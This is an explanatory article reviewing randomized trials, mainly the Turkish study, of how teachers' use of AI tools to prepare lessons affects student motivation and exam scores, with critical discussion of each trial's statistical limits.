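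In both trials, teachers with less confidence in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston warn that checking the AI's output may also be a bigger task for these teachers. For example, someone teaching electricity for the first time benefits most from a ready-made explanation but is also the least likely to notice if it is wrong.

Miller, who runs a school research center in Bradford, argues that writing a quiz makes a teacher think about what students might get wrong, so a teacher who has only read an AI-written quiz may be less ready to deal with the answers. Miller admits that teachers who use a colleague's slides have the same problem. The EEF is concerned enough about people leaving their thinking to AI to include the topic in a £2.5 million research fund.

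### Newer models and trials to come

The quality results above come from older models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a version of LLaMA-2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o inside Aila. Current models make fewer factual mistakes and can follow much longer instructions, so they would probably write better plans, though how much better is hard to guess. The educators' main complaints were about discussion, group work and support for particular students, and a stronger model would still have no first-hand information about the class.

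A better model may also save little extra time, because Aila's main limitation in the trial was that teachers seldom needed what it does. They might get more from a tool that can open last year's slides, adapt them for this year's class and save them back to the shared folder, which is closer to what agents do with code. Teachers are beginning to get such tools. EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* reports that the product includes the coding agent Claude Code and that Anthropic plans to study its effect on teachers' well-being and practice in Detroit's public schools.

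The next English trial will test guidance for teachers in colleges for 16- to 19-year-olds. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* explains that, from February 2027, randomly chosen departments will get a short guide to Microsoft Copilot, while the others carry on as usual with any AI tools they like. Teachers will keep diaries again, but the researchers also plan to observe some lessons. Observing lessons is better than ranking worksheets, because a plan that looks good on paper can fail in class. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which students reported that AI-assisted classes were less interesting and that they felt less motivated to learn.

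## What happened to students when teachers in Turkey used AI to prepare lessons

The trial that Barshay describes is the most direct evidence so far on how students fare when their teachers prepare lessons with AI. It ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 at 14 middle and high schools in a private chain in Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 paper by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports that students became less motivated when their teachers received an AI assistant, while average exam scores did not change.

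### Departments assigned by chance

The analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a newsletter post, the researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject departments instead of individual teachers. Teachers in a department often share materials. If only half of a school's math teachers had received the tool, their worksheets would soon have reached the other half's students.

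One group of departments carried on as usual, a second received the tool, and a third received the tool plus weekly emails showing each teacher their own usage. The tool was an assistant rather than an agent. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could draw on a database of materials from Turkey's official curriculum. It had ready-made options for tasks such as planning a lesson, writing an exam or dealing with a common misconception. Teachers got an hour of training.

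Outside examiners ran the exams, so teachers could not raise the results by marking generously. The researchers also adjusted for students' earlier performance. To measure intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake, they asked students how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course. They also asked how confident students were in their own abilities.

Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, counts more than 14,000 student-course combinations, or about five courses per student. Departments in one school could be in different groups, so the same student might have had AI-assisted math and ordinary history. The 14,000 ratings provide much less information than 14,000 independent ones would, because one unpopular chemistry teacher can lower a hundred of them at once. The precision of the results depends more on the number of departments, which was 85.

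The researchers did not survey motivation or confidence before the trial. Random assignment makes a big initial difference between the groups unlikely, but nobody can check for a small one, and the effect on motivation is also small.

### What teachers asked for

About 66% of the teachers' conversations with the tool were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabi. Only 16% were about helping particular students, correcting misconceptions or giving feedback. This emphasis on materials is probably typical. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* cites a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, in which three quarters used AI to develop curriculum resources.

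The median conversation contained two prompts, which Sungu and colleagues take as a sign that teachers mostly accepted what the tool wrote. They may be right, but the number of prompts doesn't show whether teachers edited the output outside the tool. In England's Aila trial, many teachers adapted the assistant's output before using it in class, according to the Education Endowment Foundation.

### How large the effects were

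The table shows how far each effect would move a student who would otherwise score exactly in the middle, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Students | Effect | Middling student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 SD | 46th |
| Exam scores | All | No significant change | – |
| Exam scores | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.129 SD | 45th |
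| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.183 SD | 43rd |

A drop of 0.11 SD in motivation is modest. If someone picked one student at random from each group, the student whose teacher had the tool would be the more motivated one about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally motivated. Most students would not notice this difference, but a school chain might reasonably be concerned if it caused the same drop in every subject.

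Teachers could not have noticed this effect either. Average motivation in a class of 25 varies by about 0.2 SD by chance, depending on which students are in it, which is nearly twice the size of the effect. Teachers' impressions are therefore weak evidence in either direction. On average, their beliefs about whether AI helps students learn didn't change during the trial, but those who had already used AI heavily became more pessimistic and those who had used it little became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are at first amazed by a tool that answers any request immediately, and notice its drawbacks later.

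The average exam score did not change, but many students already scored near the maximum, so small gains or losses among the strongest students could have gone undetected.

### Why the lessons may have become less interesting

In *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, Pedro (2026) summarizes the researchers' two main explanations. The first is that AI-written material replaces the teacher's own voice, including the examples and jokes that make a course feel like the work of a particular person. Sungu told Barshay that such material may be "technically good enough" but that lessons become more boring when everything is uniform. The second is that teachers who let AI plan a lesson think less about it, which is similar to Miller's worry about AI-written quizzes.

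Kirschner, an education researcher who is very critical of AI in schools, gives the most weight to the second because he considers choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions central to teaching.

Sungu's own university teaching suggests a more ordinary reason. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column, Sungu says that AI output looks great at first, but the examples and numbers don't make sense unless he works through them. He spends as much time on corrections as he saved. A teacher who didn't make those corrections would hand out confusing exercises, and confused students tend to enjoy a subject less.

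All of this is guesswork, because the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials the tool produced. Other explanations fit equally well. Homework and exams were among teachers' most common requests, and students may get more of both when a new exercise sheet takes a minute to make. The extra work could make a course less enjoyable even if every sheet were excellent and reflected the teacher's personality.

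Teachers can also lose their own voice without AI. They have always used textbooks, and many schools in the English trials had ready-made slides for every lesson. To find out whether AI itself lowered motivation, researchers would need a third group of classes, in which teachers use a colleague's materials. If motivation fell there too, that would suggest the problem is borrowed material in general.

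### Students of weaker teachers

The fall in exam scores among students of lower-performing teachers is the trial's most worrying result, but also one of its less certain ones. The researchers ranked teachers by how well their students had done before the trial, compared with the students of colleagues in the same department. This is an imperfect measure of teaching ability, because a good teacher will look weak if the school puts its struggling students together in that teacher's class. The scores may therefore have fallen because the students were weaker rather than because the teachers were, perhaps because the tool wrote materials for a typical student and nobody made them easier.

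The ceiling on exam scores could also have produced part of the pattern. If students of stronger teachers were already close to full marks, their scores had little room to change, and an equal loss of learning in both groups would have shown up mainly among students of weaker teachers. Kirschner reports no reliable harm among students of stronger teachers and perhaps a small benefit. A clear benefit would be hard to explain by the ceiling, but a small, uncertain one doesn't rule the ceiling out. A significant effect in one group and none in the other also doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

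The more outcomes and groups of teachers researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a significant result by chance. In ten independent comparisons with no real effects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. But exam scores and confidence both fell among these students, which supports the finding, and the ceiling on exam scores doesn't directly affect the confidence survey.

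Sungu suggests that stronger teachers revise the AI's output, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is plausible, and if it is right, AI is less likely to narrow the differences between teachers. In the English trials, the teachers who saved the most preparation time included those with the least confidence in their subject. If these teachers also edit the least, large time savings could mean they are editing too little.

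But AI help doesn't always work this way. In the trial of live suggestions for human tutors, the students of weaker tutors gained most, and their pass rates rose by 9 percentage points, according to the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). A tutor who gets a suggestion during a session can apply it to a mistake the student has just made and see at once whether it helps, while a teacher preparing next week's worksheet doesn't get that feedback.

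### A comparison between two kinds of AI use

As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the result is the effect of providing this tool with an hour of training, rather than the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Sungu thinks this may make the harm look smaller than it is. Suppose preparing lessons with AI lowers motivation by 0.2 SD, every teacher who gets the tool uses it, and 45% of the other teachers use ChatGPT in the same way. The difference between the groups would be 0.11 SD.

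The trial found a larger drop in motivation among teachers who had already been heavy AI users, which fits this argument poorly. Heavy users in the comparison group presumably kept using AI, so the new tool should have made the least difference to these teachers. Perhaps they adopted it much more enthusiastically than the others. The tool may also have been worse than what they would otherwise have used, in which case the result reflects this product more than AI in general.

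### Why tutoring trials don't answer the question

Most trials that measure students' learning give AI to the students. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes Google's trial in Sierra Leone, where students used Gemini themselves, two to a device, and math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations. This result shows what AI can do when it responds to students during a lesson, not when it prepares a lesson for a teacher to give.

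AI can also cause different problems when students use it than when teachers do. The OECD describes an earlier experiment in Turkey in which students did better at practice problems with GPT-4 but 17% worse once they no longer had it. Those students had come to rely on the AI. In the trial by Sungu and colleagues, only the teachers received the tool, so only they could have come to depend on it.

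### Other trials that gave AI to teachers

Few trials have given AI to teachers and then tested their students. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes one that compared students whose lessons were planned entirely by ChatGPT with students whose lessons were planned by teachers. Scores on a 25-question test did not differ significantly (t = 0.851, p = 0.400), and the paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the t and p values imply that only about 40 students took part, and a trial of that size would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time.

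A much larger trial is under way in Bogotá, Colombia, and its early results are more favorable than Turkey's. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports on math teachers in low-income public schools who received ShaIA, a lesson-planning assistant. The teacher describes the class and picks the 10 to 15 factors that matter most for it from a list of 35. ShaIA suggests a strategy for each factor and uses the teacher's choices when it writes plans and activities. The program also offered teachers an opening training session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. This support accounts for about three quarters of the program's cost of $1,096 per teacher.

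After about three months, students in schools with ShaIA answered 34.8% of the questions on a math test correctly, compared with 31.6% in the other schools, according to IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales estimate the gain at 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The upper figure deserves almost no weight because it rests on comparisons among just eight schools, and the researchers treat such figures as an upper bound.

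The evidence for even a 0.2 SD gain is weak. The researchers tested students in 29 schools not chosen at random, and some schools assigned to receive ShaIA had declined it. Among the 20 tested schools from groups in which every school kept its original assignment, the estimate falls to between 0.06 and 0.13 SD, which chance could explain. IPA also reports that teachers' planning time and classroom practices had barely changed, so it isn't clear what would have raised scores so quickly.

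The Bogotá results are consistent with the Turkish ones. Neither trial has found a reliable change in average scores in its strictest comparison, and the Colombian students, who got about a third of the questions right, had far more room to improve. The final tests, planned for late 2026, are due to cover a random sample of schools after teachers have had the tool for about a year. If the gain holds up in those tests, the extra training and the questions about the class would be natural explanations.

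Two more trials should help to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. Lopez, Molina and Zarate (2025) registered one of them in *AI in the Classroom*. It covers 390 public primary schools in Lima, Peru, half of which were assigned to a day of AI training for teachers followed by months of support. The World Bank's *Artificial intelligence in action in Latin America's schools* (2026) reports that the participating teachers used AI more, wrote better prompts and evaluated its output more critically. The Turkish teachers may have lacked these habits. Students' math and reading scores will be used to test whether the habits matter, and the trial is large enough to detect an effect of about 0.075 standard deviations.

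*The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl et al., 2026) describes a plan to give math teachers in the Dominican Republic one of three AI platforms, with training, and to test their students at the end of the school year. The trial covers 400 schools and runs until January 2027. Because it uses three platforms, it can also show whether the choice of tool matters, though differences between them will be harder to detect than their combined effect.

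### Would a better model change the result?

GPT-4o is far behind current models, so if the Turkish students were bored or confused by exercises that didn't quite make sense, a newer model would probably have helped. It might have helped most in the classes of teachers who edited least, since any errors there reached the students uncorrected.

Lightly edited AI text can be good enough for students in some settings. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the education company Eedi had expert tutors check every message that a model called LearnLM drafted for students in a math chat. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with no more than a character or two changed. The 165 students in the trial did at least as well with LearnLM as with human tutors on every measure. But the tutors had read and judged even the drafts they barely changed, and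 each message answered one student's question.

There are also reasons to expect little change. The Turkish tool could already draw on the official curriculum, and nobody has shown that errors in its materials caused the drop in motivation. If the cause was a loss of variety or of the teacher's own preparation, more polished output could make things worse, because teachers have less reason to rewrite a worksheet that looks finished. Kirschner complains that whenever a study finds harm, enthusiasts reply that the next version will be better. He has a point that enthusiasts should have to supply the evidence, though in this case the next version is much better at many tasks.

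Better models seem more likely to prevent the fall in exam scores than the fall in motivation. Clearer explanations and correct exercises should help students learn the material, but they don't give teachers a reason to care about a lesson they made with two prompts.

An agent with access to a teacher's old slides could change more than a better assistant would, because it could copy the teacher's style and examples and check which questions the class got wrong last week. That would address some of the complaints about generic material. But it would also let the teacher skip even the two prompts. If the harm comes from teachers no longer thinking through their lessons, an agent that imitates them well would make the problem harder to notice.
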